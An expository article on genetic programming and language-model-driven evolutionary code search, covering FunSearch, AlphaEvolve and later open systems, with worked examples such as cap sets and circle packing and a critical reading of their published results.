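A representation has good locality if small changes to a program usually cause small changes in what it does. Program trees often have poor locality. There are ten ways to change a single node in the perfect program, $x\cdot x+(x+1)$, and all of them raise the error. Six raise it to 4, the same error as $x\cdot x+1$, which is much less similar to the perfect program. Changing the top + to − raises it to 12, nearly as bad as the worst starting program. So a program can be one edit away from the answer and still score poorly.

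Changes near the top of a program tree tend to matter most because the results of everything below pass through the nodes there. Some forms of crossover therefore swap only subtrees from the same position in both parents, or of similar size. These restrictions make a typical change less drastic, but the effect of a single edit is still unpredictable.

Geometric semantic genetic programming, introduced in 2012, works on outputs instead. For numerical tasks, its crossover can make a child that runs both parents and averages their results. The average of $x\cdot x+1$ and $x+1$ outputs 1, 1, 2 and 4, for an error of 4. A child's error cannot exceed the average of its parents' errors, which here is 5. However, each child contains both parents in full, so programs roughly double in size every generation unless the system simplifies them or stores shared parts only once.

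### Running out of variety

If the best program's share of the population doubles each generation, it can grow from 1 in 1,000 to more than half in nine generations. Researchers call this premature convergence when it happens before the search has found a good solution.

Crossover can't restore an operation that has disappeared from the population. If all four programs in the example were $x+1$, crossover could only make trees from +, $x$ and 1. No child could contain $x^2$ unless mutation reintroduced multiplication.

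The usual remedies are more mutation, lower selection pressure, a larger population, or dividing the population into islands that occasionally exchange programs. As a rule of thumb, there may be a problem if fewer than 90% of the programs are distinct. A higher percentage is only weak evidence of diversity, because programs that differ only in useless code count as distinct even though they do the same thing.

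### Lists and graphs

Programs don't have to be trees. Linear genetic programming evolves a list of instructions that read and write a few storage locations, called registers. With one register, $r$, the target is

```
r = x * x
r = r + x
r = r + 1
```

When programs are lists of instructions, crossover swaps sections of those lists. Graph representations let several parts of a program share an intermediate result, which a tree would have to recompute for each use. Cartesian genetic programming, the best-known example, stores the graph as a list of whole numbers and has traditionally relied on mutation.

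The choice of representation may matter a great deal. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) collected the best published results of two systems, each with 100 runs per task and 300,000 programs per run. PushGP, which evolves lists of instructions, solved a task called Mirror Image in all 100 runs, while G3P, which builds programs from a grammar, solved it once. On another task, Vectors Summed, PushGP succeeded in 11 runs and G3P in 85. The systems also differ in how they vary programs, so representation may explain only part of these differences.

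### Results on ordinary programming tasks

In 2021, genetic programming and language models performed about equally well on small programming exercises. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) reports that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, could solve 24 of the 29 exercises in one suite, while a single type of genetic programming had solved up to 25 across published studies.

In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) used a harder suite of 25 tasks from coding competitions and programming courses. One task is to return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if its length is even. They ran PushGP 100 times on each task with a population of 1,000 and a limit of 1,200 generations, so a run could produce about 1.2 million programs. They used settings that had worked best in earlier research, with mutation and no crossover. Each run received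 200 examples of inputs and correct outputs, and succeeded only if its program was right on all of them and on 2,000 further examples.

PushGP solved 17 of the 25 tasks at least once. With 50 examples instead of 200, it solved 14. Parent selection made a large difference in earlier work with this suite. Standard lexicase selection, which chooses parents by comparing programs on one example at a time, solved 13 tasks, while a version that used a random subset of the examples in each generation solved 17.

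Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. GPT-4o solved 18 tasks at least once in 100 separate requests when given both a description and examples, and 15 when given only examples. The researchers concluded that there was no clear winner, but counting a task as solved after one success in 100 doesn't show how reliable each method was. PushGP succeeded in more than half its runs on only five tasks. Based on the success rates in their results, one PushGP run per task would solve about 4.4 of the 25 tasks on average. One GPT-4o request per task would solve about 5.7 with only examples and 13.5 with both a description and examples.

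GPT-4o's training data may include solutions to some of these tasks, since many of them are online, and later models write code much better. But GPT-4o failed five of the tasks that PushGP solved, whichever kind of prompt was used. PushGP solved four of these in at most 3 of 100 runs each, and the fifth, Snow Day, in 12.

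## A language-model-driven run, step by step

When Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP with GPT-4o, only PushGP could build on its earlier attempts, because GPT-4o answered each request separately. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve put a language model inside the evolutionary loop, where it revises programs that have already scored well. FunSearch is simpler, and its designers published more of it, so it is easier to follow first.

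### The cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors of length $n$, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector. Addition is done entry by entry, keeping only the remainder after division by 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given $n$.

For $n=2$ there are nine vectors, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of size 4. The set can't also include 02, because 00 + 01 + 02 = 00, and the other four remaining vectors fail in a similar way. On a three-by-three grid, three vectors add up to zero exactly when they lie on a line, if lines may wrap around from one edge to the opposite one.

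Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to $n=6$. For $n=8$ there are 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at about $3^{1600}$. The largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 vectors.

### A skeleton with one function to evolve

The researchers wrote nearly all of the program and left FunSearch a single function to change. A simplified version of the program follows.

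```
def solve(n):                       # fixed
    vectors = all vectors of length n, highest priority first
    capset = []
    for v in vectors:
        if v can join capset without breaking the rule:
            capset.append(v)
    return capset

def priority(v, n):                 # FunSearch changes only this
    return 0.0
```

The function `priority` gives every vector a number. The fixed part, or skeleton, then goes through the vectors from highest number to lowest and adds each one that keeps the set a cap set. The evaluator runs this program, confirms that the result is a cap set, and returns its size as the score.

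The skeleton does the checking, so any priority function that runs gives a valid cap set, and the language model only has to find a good order. This arrangement can in principle produce any cap set, because a function that returned 1 for the set's members and 0 for everything else would rebuild it.

The starting function returns 0 for every vector, so they all tie, and the order in which the computer lists them determines which ones the procedure keeps. In ordinary counting order, it keeps the vectors that use only the first two of the three digits. For $n=8$, that gives $2^8 = 256$ vectors, about half the size of the record at the time.

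A skeleton is optional, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that results tended to be much better with one. Without it, the model uses samples to rewrite routine code and has more chances to make a mistake that breaks the whole program.

### One step of FunSearch

Each step starts in the program database, which holds the population in separate islands. The database picks an island at random and then two programs from it, favouring higher-scoring and shorter ones. These two programs become versions 0 and 1 in the prompt, which for the cap set problem looks like this.

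```
def priority_v0(v, n):
    ...                 # the lower-scoring program
def priority_v1(v, n):
    ...                 # the higher-scoring program
def priority_v2(v, n):
                        # the model continues from here
```

The prompt lists earlier programs from worst to best, without their scores. Since version 1 is better than version 0, a model that has learned to continue patterns in code may well write a version 2 that is better still. Prompts with two earlier programs worked better than prompts with one, but adding more brought diminishing returns.

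The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. The researchers chose a fast model over a slower one that wrote better programs because they needed many samples. They report that the results did not depend much on the choice of model, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

The model writes several versions for each prompt, and FunSearch sends them to the evaluators. An evaluator can run a program for several values of $n$ and combine the sizes into one score, for instance by taking the mean. FunSearch adds the programs that run properly to the island their parents came from. Typically, 15 copies of the model's sampling process feed 150 evaluators. No part waits for the others to finish a round, so one slow program doesn't hold up the search.

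### What came out

For $n=8$, FunSearch found a priority function that produces a cap set of 512 vectors. The function raises or lowers a vector's priority partly according to whether its digits in positions $i$ and $-i$ match, where $-i$ counts from the end. This pattern led the researchers to think about reflections, and they simplified the code by hand into an explicit description of the set. The description shares features with the Hill cap, a set of 112 vectors that is the largest possible for $n=6$. A list of the 512 vectors would have been equally valid but much harder to learn from.

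Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 25% chance of reaching it at least once, so a few failed runs are weak evidence of what the method can do on a problem this hard.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
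| Language | Python | Any |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Metrics | One | Several at once |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Better models help |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background material and feedback |

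The table describes typical use, not a test of both systems on the same problem, so it can't show which change reduced the number of samples. A stronger model and a fuller prompt probably each make the other more useful. FunSearch's prompt contains only two short functions, which may be why a larger model didn't help FunSearch.

### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

The user first puts the comments `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around the code that may change. Everything outside the markers stays fixed, including the function that computes the score. A program can have several marked blocks. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains a neural network to classify images, with the network's design in a marked block and the scoring function outside.

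An iteration then has six steps:

```
parent, inspirations = database.sample()
prompt  = build_prompt(parent, inspirations)
edit    = model.generate(prompt)
child   = apply(edit, parent)
scores  = evaluator(child)
database.add(child, scores)
```

The parent is the program that the model will edit. The inspirations are other programs that the model can borrow ideas from, so a single edit can act as both mutation and crossover. The prompt sampler combines these programs, their scores, the rules for writing edits, and a request for a new idea into a prompt. In the image example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and the inspiration 79.6%.

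Users can add equations, explanations or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also supply alternative wordings for parts of it, and the sampler chooses among them at random. The same parent program can then appear in different prompts, which can make the edits more varied.

Next, AlphaEvolve sends the prompt to one of two models. In the 2025 experiments, these were Gemini 2.0 Flash and the slower but more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash lets the system try more ideas per hour, while Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

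The model replies with a short explanation and one or more search-and-replace edits. Each edit contains a piece of the current program and the text to replace it. In the image example, one edit raises the number of blocks of layers in the network from three to six, and another switches to a training method that discourages large weights. For a program of several hundred lines, this format saves the model from repeating unchanged code. However, an edit can't be applied if even one character of the copied piece differs from the program. If the code is very short, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

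AlphaEvolve then tests the child in stages. An easy test comes first, and only programs that do well enough go on to harder ones. Suppose the easy test takes a minute, the full test takes an hour, and 80 of 100 programs fail the easy test. Testing then takes about 22 hours of computing, compared with 100 hours if every program took the full test. However, the easy test may eliminate a program that would have done well on the harder cases.

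Evaluation can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising for more than one metric often improved results even on the one they cared about. They suggest this is because programs that score well on different metrics tend to work differently, so the prompts contain a wider range of ideas. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

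A single evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing, which makes parallel machines important. AlphaEvolve developed its program for faster matrix multiplication through a chain of 15 mutations. If each evaluation had taken 100 hours on one machine, the chain would have taken about two months. Splitting each evaluation evenly across 100 machines would reduce the total to 15 hours.

Finally, the child goes into the program database with its scores and output. The database combines islands with a method that keeps the best program of each kind, so future prompts can draw on a variety of good programs.

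The prompts can evolve too. In an extra step, the model suggests instructions and background for its own later prompts, and AlphaEvolve keeps these suggestions in a second database.

### An illustrative iteration on circle packing

The following iteration is made up for illustration, but its scores follow from geometry. The task is again the 26-circle problem.

The parent divides the square into a six-by-six grid of cells and puts a circle in each of the first 26.

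```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def pack():
    circles = []
    for i in range(26):
        row, col = divmod(i, 6)
        circles.append(((col + 0.5)/6, (row + 0.5)/6, 1/12))
    return circles
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

Each radius is 1/12, so the score is 26/12, or about 2.167. Ten cells are empty.

The prompt, in outline, contains:

- **Task:** place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps and maximise the sum of the radii.
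- **Inspiration, score 2.497:** a program that makes a four-by-four grid of large circles and puts small circles in the gaps.
- **Current program, score 2.167:** the parent's code.
- **Instructions:** suggest an improvement and write it as search-and-replace edits.

The model might reply that 26 is one more than 25, so a five-by-five grid would waste less space, and the last circle could go in a gap as it does in the inspiration. Its edit is:

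```
SEARCH
    for i in range(26):
        row, col = divmod(i, 6)
        circles.append(((col + 0.5)/6, (row + 0.5)/6, 1/12))
REPLACE WITH
    for i in range(25):
        row, col = divmod(i, 5)
        circles.append(((col + 0.5)/5, (row + 0.5)/5, 1/10))
    circles.append((0.2, 0.2, 0.0414))
```

The evaluator runs the child, finds no overlaps beyond rounding error, and returns

$$25 \times 0.1 + 0.0414 = 2.5414 .$$

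The child beats both programs in the prompt, although its parent was the weaker of the two. The database stores it, and a later iteration may use it as a parent.

A last circle with radius 0.05 would have made the packing invalid. The centre of the gap is about 0.1414 from the nearest circle centres, so the circle would have overlapped its neighbours by about 0.0086. In Google's tutorial for the Google Cloud version of AlphaEvolve, such a program gets a score of minus infinity and a message about what went wrong, which can then appear in later prompts. FunSearch discards such programs, so later prompts contain nothing about the error.

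### What the user supplies today

In the Google Cloud version, Google runs the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler. The user is responsible for the evaluator, as Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* details the inputs.

| The user supplies | Limits and advice |
|---|---|
| Problem description | At most 5,000 characters |
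| Starting program | At least one marked block with working code; ideally no more than 50 files and 5,000 lines |
| Background material (optional) | Ideally under 200,000 tokens |
| Choice of models (optional) | One or two, with a weight for each |
| Budget | 2 to 100,000 programs, with a default of 100; up to 30 at a time and up to 7 days |
| Evaluator | Preferably no more than 3 to 5 scores, where higher is better, plus comments for the model; cut off each program after 30 minutes at most |

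If each evaluation takes 30 minutes and 30 run at a time, a search can score only about 10,000 programs in seven days. To use the full budget of 100,000, it would have to write and score each program in about three minutes on average.

The evaluator runs on the user's own computers, so a company can keep the evaluator, its data and any private code it calls from Google. The company must still send Google the starting program, which Google's models edit. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) describes running the evaluator locally as important for companies with code they cannot share, but this protects only code outside the starting program.

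By default, the prompt includes only the marked blocks, not the code around them. Google Cloud recommends including the full program when the edits require complex reasoning about its structure. The default model depends on when the experiment starts. It is Gemini 3.8 Flash for experiments started between September 29 and October 25, 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon for those started on or after October 26. It is safer to choose the model explicitly if the search may need to be repeated.

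Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* calls for a clean, working starting program, but that program can score poorly. The tutorial's circle-packing program is an extreme case. It places one circle in the centre, eight in an inner ring and 16 in an outer ring, and leaves the 26th in a corner. The outer ring is so wide that the code has to move all 16 centres to within 0.01 of a wall. Seventeen of the 26 circles therefore have a radius of at most 0.01, and almost any sensible edit would help. The tutorial's default budget is only ten programs, so a rising score there confirms little more than that the loop works.

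Users often have to revise these inputs after seeing what AlphaEvolve does with them. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes, many details of an experiment become clear only once it is running.

### What Google has not published

Romera-Paredes and colleagues released FunSearch's evolutionary algorithm and a simple version of the whole pipeline that runs one step at a time. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's parts but leave out many of the settings needed to rebuild it.

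The biggest gap in the white paper is its account of the program database, whose algorithm it describes only as "inspired by a combination of" two published methods. The paper doesn't give the number of islands, how often they exchange programs, how the database sorts programs into kinds, or the probability that a given program becomes a parent. It also omits how often each Gemini model was used in the experiments, how many inspirations went into a prompt, how AlphaEvolve scores an evolved prompt, and what happens when an edit doesn't match the code.

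The product documentation adds only a few details about the selection process, and the rest remains undisclosed. Google Cloud confirms that the system restarts islands and lets users set the model weights and how often parents come from the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one metric without being worse on another.

Customers can therefore run AlphaEvolve but cannot tell which of its parts is responsible for a result. Developers of open versions had to fill the gaps with their own designs, so results from those versions are not direct evidence about AlphaEvolve.

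### What ShinkaEvolve adds

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) keeps AlphaEvolve's marked blocks and search-and-replace edits, but sometimes prompts the model for a full rewrite or a combination of two programs instead. If an edit is invalid, the system gives the model the reason and prompts it for another.

One addition is a check for near-duplicates before evaluation. A separate model turns each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs get similar lists. If a new program is too close to one already on its island, for example with a similarity above 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system rejects the program if the difference isn't. This check requires extra model calls but can avoid an evaluation, so it should help most when evaluation is slow.

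ShinkaEvolve also learns which language model to use. It gives a model credit according to

$$\text{credit} = e^{\max(r-b,\,0)} - 1 ,$$

where $r$ is the child's score and $b$ is the score of its parent or of the starting program, whichever is higher. A child that is no better than $b$ earns nothing. An improvement of 1 earns 1.72, which is about 16 times as much as an improvement of 0.1. The system rescales these credits for each task, so the exact numbers matter less than the shape of the curve, which favours models that make occasional large improvements over models that make frequent small ones. Models with more credit get more of the later requests, but the system keeps trying the others in case they become useful.

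Finally, a language model periodically reviews recent programs, summarises what seems to work, and adds recommendations to later prompts. Those prompts can then draw on lessons from more programs than the few they include.

The program ShinkaEvolve found for the 26 circles does much more than lay out a grid. It starts by placing circles in a spiral, in the corners and along the edges, then improves the layout with a gradient-based optimiser. It also makes random changes, some of which temporarily lower the score, to escape from layouts that no small adjustment can improve. The figure of about 150 samples counts only the programs that the language models proposed, and each program could try many packings when it ran.

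### What CodeEvolve adds

In CodeEvolve, prompts form a population alongside the programs. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, define the fitness of a prompt as the highest score of any program that came from it:

$$f_{\text{prompt}}(P) = \max_{S \text{ from } P} f_{\text{sol}}(S) ,$$

where $f_{\text{sol}}(S)$ is the fitness of program $S$. Taking the maximum suits a search that needs only one excellent program. A prompt that led to nine failures and one packing of 2.60 ranks above a prompt that led to ten packings of 2.55. But it also rewards luck, and prompts that the system uses often get more chances to be lucky.

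CodeEvolve creates programs in two ways. To refine a good program, it shows the model that program, the prompt that produced it, and several of its ancestors. Including the ancestors encourages further small changes in the same direction. To explore, CodeEvolve picks a program and a prompt at random and has a language model write a richer prompt from them. It leaves out the ancestors so that the next program can depart from their approach. When the best score stops rising, CodeEvolve explores more often, then gradually returns to its usual balance once progress resumes.

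Both methods also show the model a few other programs as inspirations, as AlphaEvolve does. Assumpção and colleagues prefer this to splicing two programs together because a search-and-replace edit changes only one program. True crossover would therefore have to find compatible pieces in both parents and merge them into a single consistent edit, which often goes wrong. A language model can instead adopt another program's strategy and write code for it that fits the parent.

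CodeEvolve makes its starting population more varied than FunSearch's, where every island begins with a copy of the same program. It asks the model for several independent solutions for each island before evolution begins. It also gives failed programs a score of zero and keeps their error messages for later prompts.

With these additions, CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine problem instances. This comparison doesn't control for the models or the amount of computing, because Assumpção and colleagues had only the published scores for AlphaEvolve. They also ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using the same model and evaluation budget for all three systems, and CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine instances.

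## Choosing what is searched, and how a language model changes it

### Allowed programs and likely programs

The phrase "search space" can mean either the set of programs the search is allowed to produce or the set it is likely to try. The user fixes the first through the formulation, which settles what a program must output, which parts of it may change and what the evaluator scores. The second depends on the proposal distribution.

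A program can be allowed and still have almost no chance of turning up. If each proposal has probability $q$ of being good enough, the chance that $N$ proposals include at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^N .$$

With $N=100{,}000$, the largest budget that Google Cloud offers for AlphaEvolve, success is almost certain if $q=10^{-4}$. If $q=10^{-9}$, the chance is about 0.01%, although the formulation permits the program in both cases.

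Random edits to a program tree spread probability over a wide range of programs, while a language model concentrates it on code that runs and resembles human work. In principle the model can produce any text, but a program unlike anything in its training data may be so improbable that a search with a realistic computing budget would never generate it.

Jiang and colleagues write the model's step as $\mathcal{A}_\theta(q \oplus \mathcal{C})$, where $q$ now stands for the task description, $\mathcal{C}$ for the rest of the prompt and $\theta$ for the model's weights. With the weights frozen, the search can shift the proposal distribution only by changing $\mathcal{C}$. Putting a good program in the prompt makes the model more likely to generate that program and others closely related to it.

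The choice of model also matters. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, on a fairly easy problem about autocorrelation inequalities. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still far cheaper overall, and beating the best published bound cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. However, runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones. The researchers attribute this to weaker models making proposals that are worse on average but different, which widens the range of proposals.

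### An answer, a construction or a search

The same problem allows several formulations. For the 26 circles, they are as follows.

| What evolves | What a candidate contains | What one evaluation does |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 78 numbers | Checks one packing |
| A program that constructs the answer | A rule for placing circles | Runs the rule once and checks the packing |
| A program that searches for the answer | An optimisation method | Tries many packings within a time limit and scores the best |

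Evolving a construction with a language model is slow. An ordinary numerical search can test a huge number of packings in the time the model takes to write one program. Georgiev and colleagues address this with what they call search mode. Each candidate is a search method with a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, and its fitness is the score of the best object it finds. One call to the model then produces a search that may examine millions of objects. They used search mode whenever they wanted a good object and did not need to understand the program behind it. They report much better results than from prompting for a construction directly.

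In search mode, the evaluator can start a new program from the best object found so far and score the program on the object it produces. Early in a run, this favours methods that search broadly, and later it favours methods that make fine adjustments. A program that runs late starts from a better object, so its high score may have little to do with its own method. Running only the final program from scratch may therefore not reproduce the record, and doing so can require running the whole chain of programs in order.

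Generalizer mode has a different aim, which is a single program that works for every problem size. The evaluator runs each candidate at many sizes and averages the results, so a trick that works at only one size earns little. One example concerns Kakeya sets. In a grid of $p^3$ points, where $p$ is prime and lines wrap around at the edges, a Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

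$$\tfrac14 p^3+\tfrac78 p^2-\tfrac18$$

points for every prime $p$ that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For $p=5$, that is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms match the best earlier bound, so the gain is small, but the result covers infinitely many cases, and another Google system could turn the code into a proof.

A general rule is harder to find than one good object. Surprisingly, Georgiev and colleagues got the best general programs from AlphaEvolve by giving it earlier solutions only for small sizes, which may have left it less material for special-case tricks. Scoring related problems together in one run also helped, since a method that works for one number of points in one dimension is often a good start for the next.

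### Splitting the program into three jobs

A program that searches has to choose a starting point, improve it and escape when it gets stuck. A language model that writes the whole program has to get all three right at once. In *ImprovEvolve*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) observe that models tend to fall back on off-the-shelf optimisers that work badly on packing problems. They therefore fix the structure of the search and evolve three functions inside it. One generates a starting solution, one improves a solution, and one perturbs a solution by a given amount. The fixed part looks roughly like this.

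```
best = best of improve(generate(seed)) over 10 seeds
repeat for several rounds:
    for size going from 100 down to 0.001:
        new = improve(perturb(best, size))
        if new is at least as good as best:
            best = new
return best
```

This is basin-hopping, a standard method from the 1990s. The improvement step moves a solution to the nearest local minimum, and the perturbation moves it away again so that the next improvement step may reach a lower one. Each round starts with large perturbations and ends with small ones.

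The main test was to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The larger hexagon had a side of 3.9434 in the best human packing, 3.9301 in AlphaEvolve's, 3.9249 in the one found by commercial optimisation software, and 3.9245 in ImprovEvolve's.

The comparison with GigaEvo, the open system that ImprovEvolve runs on, is a better guide to the effect of the formulation. GigaEvo evolved a single whole program under the same conditions. On the hexagon problem, the average side over three runs each was 3.9309 for whole programs and 3.9261 for the three functions. On a second problem, an autocorrelation inequality where higher is better, the averages were 0.9430 and 0.9494. Kravatskiy and colleagues call both results significant, with p-values of 0.0086 and 0.0493, but those values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected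 direction. Two-sided tests on the same figures give about 0.02 and 0.10, so the hexagon result is fairly convincing for three runs and the autocorrelation result is only suggestive.

Both stages seem necessary. The evolved program reached 3.9282 with 1,000 starting points and no perturbation, and 3.9269 with one starting point and 100 rounds of perturbation.

The program also worked for numbers of hexagons it had not been evolved on. With a larger computing budget, it set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, whereas the best whole program from GigaEvo began producing overlapping hexagons at 12. A human expert set further records for 14, 17 and 23 by making light edits to the program, such as swapping one standard optimiser for another. When Kravatskiy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro make similar edits, the 11-hexagon result worsened from 3.9245 to 3.9270.

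The three-function format excludes very few programs, because the improvement function could contain an entire search of its own. The format mostly changes which programs the model is likely to write. A formulation can therefore affect both which programs are allowed and which are likely, and the second effect may be larger.

The format also makes it easy to start from someone else's solution. On the autocorrelation problem, ImprovEvolve alone fell well short of AlphaEvolve's 0.96102. A human-edited version of the evolved program, starting from AlphaEvolve's solution, raised the record to 0.96258. But the approach only works on problems where a slightly disturbed solution is still worth repairing, as it usually is for packings.

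### Repairing several mistakes at once

In the made-up AlphaEvolve iteration, the model turned a six-by-six grid of circles into a five-by-five grid with one small extra circle. That edit changed five numbers and added a line, and none of these six changes raises the score alone. For example, enlarging the circles first makes them overlap, and removing the 26th circle first lowers the score or makes the packing invalid. A random search that makes one change at a time would have to accept a worse program along the way, while a language model can make all six changes together.

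Lehman and colleagues tested this ability on deliberately broken programs in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). One task was 4-parity, in which a function takes four bits and returns whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The researchers took a working program, added one to five bugs, and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. They compared genetic programming's random mutation with mutation by a small language model with 300 million weights, which they had trained on programmers' edits.

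Random mutation's success rate fell roughly exponentially as the number of bugs rose. With five bugs, it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so its true success rate is probably below 0.003%. The language model's success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug. The researchers attribute the advantage to the model's training on edits.

One would expect the exponential fall if random repairs are independent, just as a random search needs about $N^k$ attempts to get $k$ unrelated tasks right at once. A language model's repairs are not independent, because once it recognises the function, it can identify all the mistakes.

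The test favours the model in some ways. Parity is a textbook function that was very likely in the model's training data, and the model can use clues such as variable names, which random mutation ignores. An evolutionary search also does not need to fix every bug in one step if each fix raises the score. A random edit takes far less computation than a call to a model, so with only one or two bugs, random edits might still produce a working program with less computation overall. The model has the greatest advantage when several changes are useless until all of them are made.

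A language model can also act as a crossover operator. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the prompt contains several parent programs as examples, and the model continues it with a new program. The researchers tested this on programs that build simple virtual robots, starting from seven existing programs and using code models of three sizes. Including more parents in the prompt generally helped. FunSearch's designers found little benefit from using more than two, but their models had to write a much narrower kind of function, so the findings may not conflict.

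### Evolving ideas and explanations alongside the code

A small change of strategy often requires a large change to the code. In bin packing, for instance, replacing the rule "choose the bin that this item fills most completely" with "avoid gaps too small for any later item" changes one short phrase but perhaps most of the function. Evolution of Heuristics therefore stores a short description of the idea with each program. The model can revise the description first and then write code to match, so the search varies ideas as well as code.

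The system also uses different prompts for different kinds of step. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five: creating initial programs, exploring, combining parents under guidance, changing a program's structure, and changing only its parameters. This gives the user some control over how far a new program departs from its parents, which FunSearch's single prompt does not offer. One weakness is that the evaluator runs only the code, so nothing checks that the description matches it.

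Guo and colleagues compared Evolution of Heuristics with FunSearch on a simulated moon landing, using GPT-4o and about 45 model calls per run. Over five runs, Evolution of Heuristics earned an average reward of 6.2 and FunSearch 9.1, where 200 counts as a successful landing, so storing ideas gave no visible advantage. A third system, EvoEngineer, averaged 66.6. Its prompts included statistics from the simulated flights, descriptions of how they failed and hints about the task. The researchers conclude that this information mattered more than the evolutionary operators. That is plausible, but the rewards varied a lot between runs (EvoEngineer's standard deviation was 56.1), and the hints contained human knowledge that the other systems lacked. Forty-five calls is also far fewer than the thousands used in the original Evolution of Heuristics experiments.

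In ReEvo, each written reflection guides the next crossover, and the model also condenses the reflections into a longer-running summary that guides mutations of the best program. A numerical score shows only that one program beat another, while a reflection can include a possible reason, such as that the winner looked at all the remaining items instead of only the next one. If that reason is right, the next edit can build on it.

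DeltaEvolve, built by Jiang and colleagues, stores a description of what each edit changed and why it seemed to help or hurt. The prompt shows the parent in full but most other programs only as these descriptions. This cut token use by about 37% on average across five kinds of task, and the results were as good as or better than with full programs.

An explanation written by a model costs extra calls and may be wrong. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, replace it with a record that ordinary code can make. After each evaluation, their system compares the new program with its parent, lists the functions and constants that differ, and notes how every metric moved:

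$$\text{changed}=\{\,n : p[n]\neq p'[n]\,\},\qquad \Delta=\mu(p')-\mu(p).$$

Here $p$ is the parent, $p'$ is the child, $p[n]$ is the code of the component called $n$, and $\mu$ is the list of metrics. Later prompts include the ten most recent records. When the search stalls, the prompt instead compares programs with the starting program to show the total effect of a series of edits, which can be a large improvement even if the last edit was a mistake.

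They tested this on programs that search a collection of documents and then use a language model to rank the results. They compared it with AdaEvolve, the same search without the records, and limited every run to 100 iterations. Averaged over 12 datasets with three runs each, the ranking-quality score on unseen questions was 0.346 with the records and 0.323 without them, a gain of about 7%. The search with records usually reached AdaEvolve's final training score in about a third of the iterations.

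It did worse on three datasets, by 26% on one. The evolved programs also used about a third more tokens per question, because the score rewarded only quality. When the score included cost, the records led to programs that were slightly more accurate and used 11% fewer tokens than AdaEvolve's.

Lin and colleagues tested the two changes separately and found that part of the gain came from showing the model more metrics. The records are also imprecise. If an edit changes three functions and the score rises, the record attributes the gain to all three together. For a program with one function, the records show only that this function changed, which may be why the method was only comparable to others on circle packing. The method seems best suited to programs with many parts and several metrics.

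### Training the model during the search

All these methods change the prompt but not the model. A few systems also update the model's weights during the run through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. The evaluator provides the reward. Updating the weights requires access to them, which usually means using an open model.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, did this with two small open models, which have 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights. At each step, the system picks 32 parent programs and the model writes 16 responses to each, or 512 in total. Training then shifts the weights towards the responses that scored better than others to the same prompt. A response gets a reward of −0.4 if it has no usable edit, −0.3 if it changes nothing, −0.2 if its program crashes, and −0.1 if its program gives an invalid answer. The system also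 penalises any program that is already in the database, because otherwise the model could get a good reward by copying the best one.

The table gives average final scores over three runs. The untrained runs had three times as many steps as the trained runs for the smaller model, and about one and a half times as many for the larger.

| Task | Model | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
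| 26 circles (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 2.3498 | 2.0991 |
| | 8 billion | 2.63598 | 2.63595 |
| Large determinant for a 29-by-29 matrix (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 0.4808 | 0.4920 |
| | 8 billion | 0.5696 | 0.5515 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5 billion | 1.6412 | 1.6766 |
| | 8 billion | 1.5210 | 1.5491 |

Wang and colleagues say that training consistently helped, which is true of the best run in each case and of the averages when both versions had the same number of steps. But on the matrix task, the small untrained model had a slightly better average than the trained one after three times as many steps. Counting steps also leaves out the computation used for training. For the 26 circles, the larger model did so well without training that there was almost no room for improvement.

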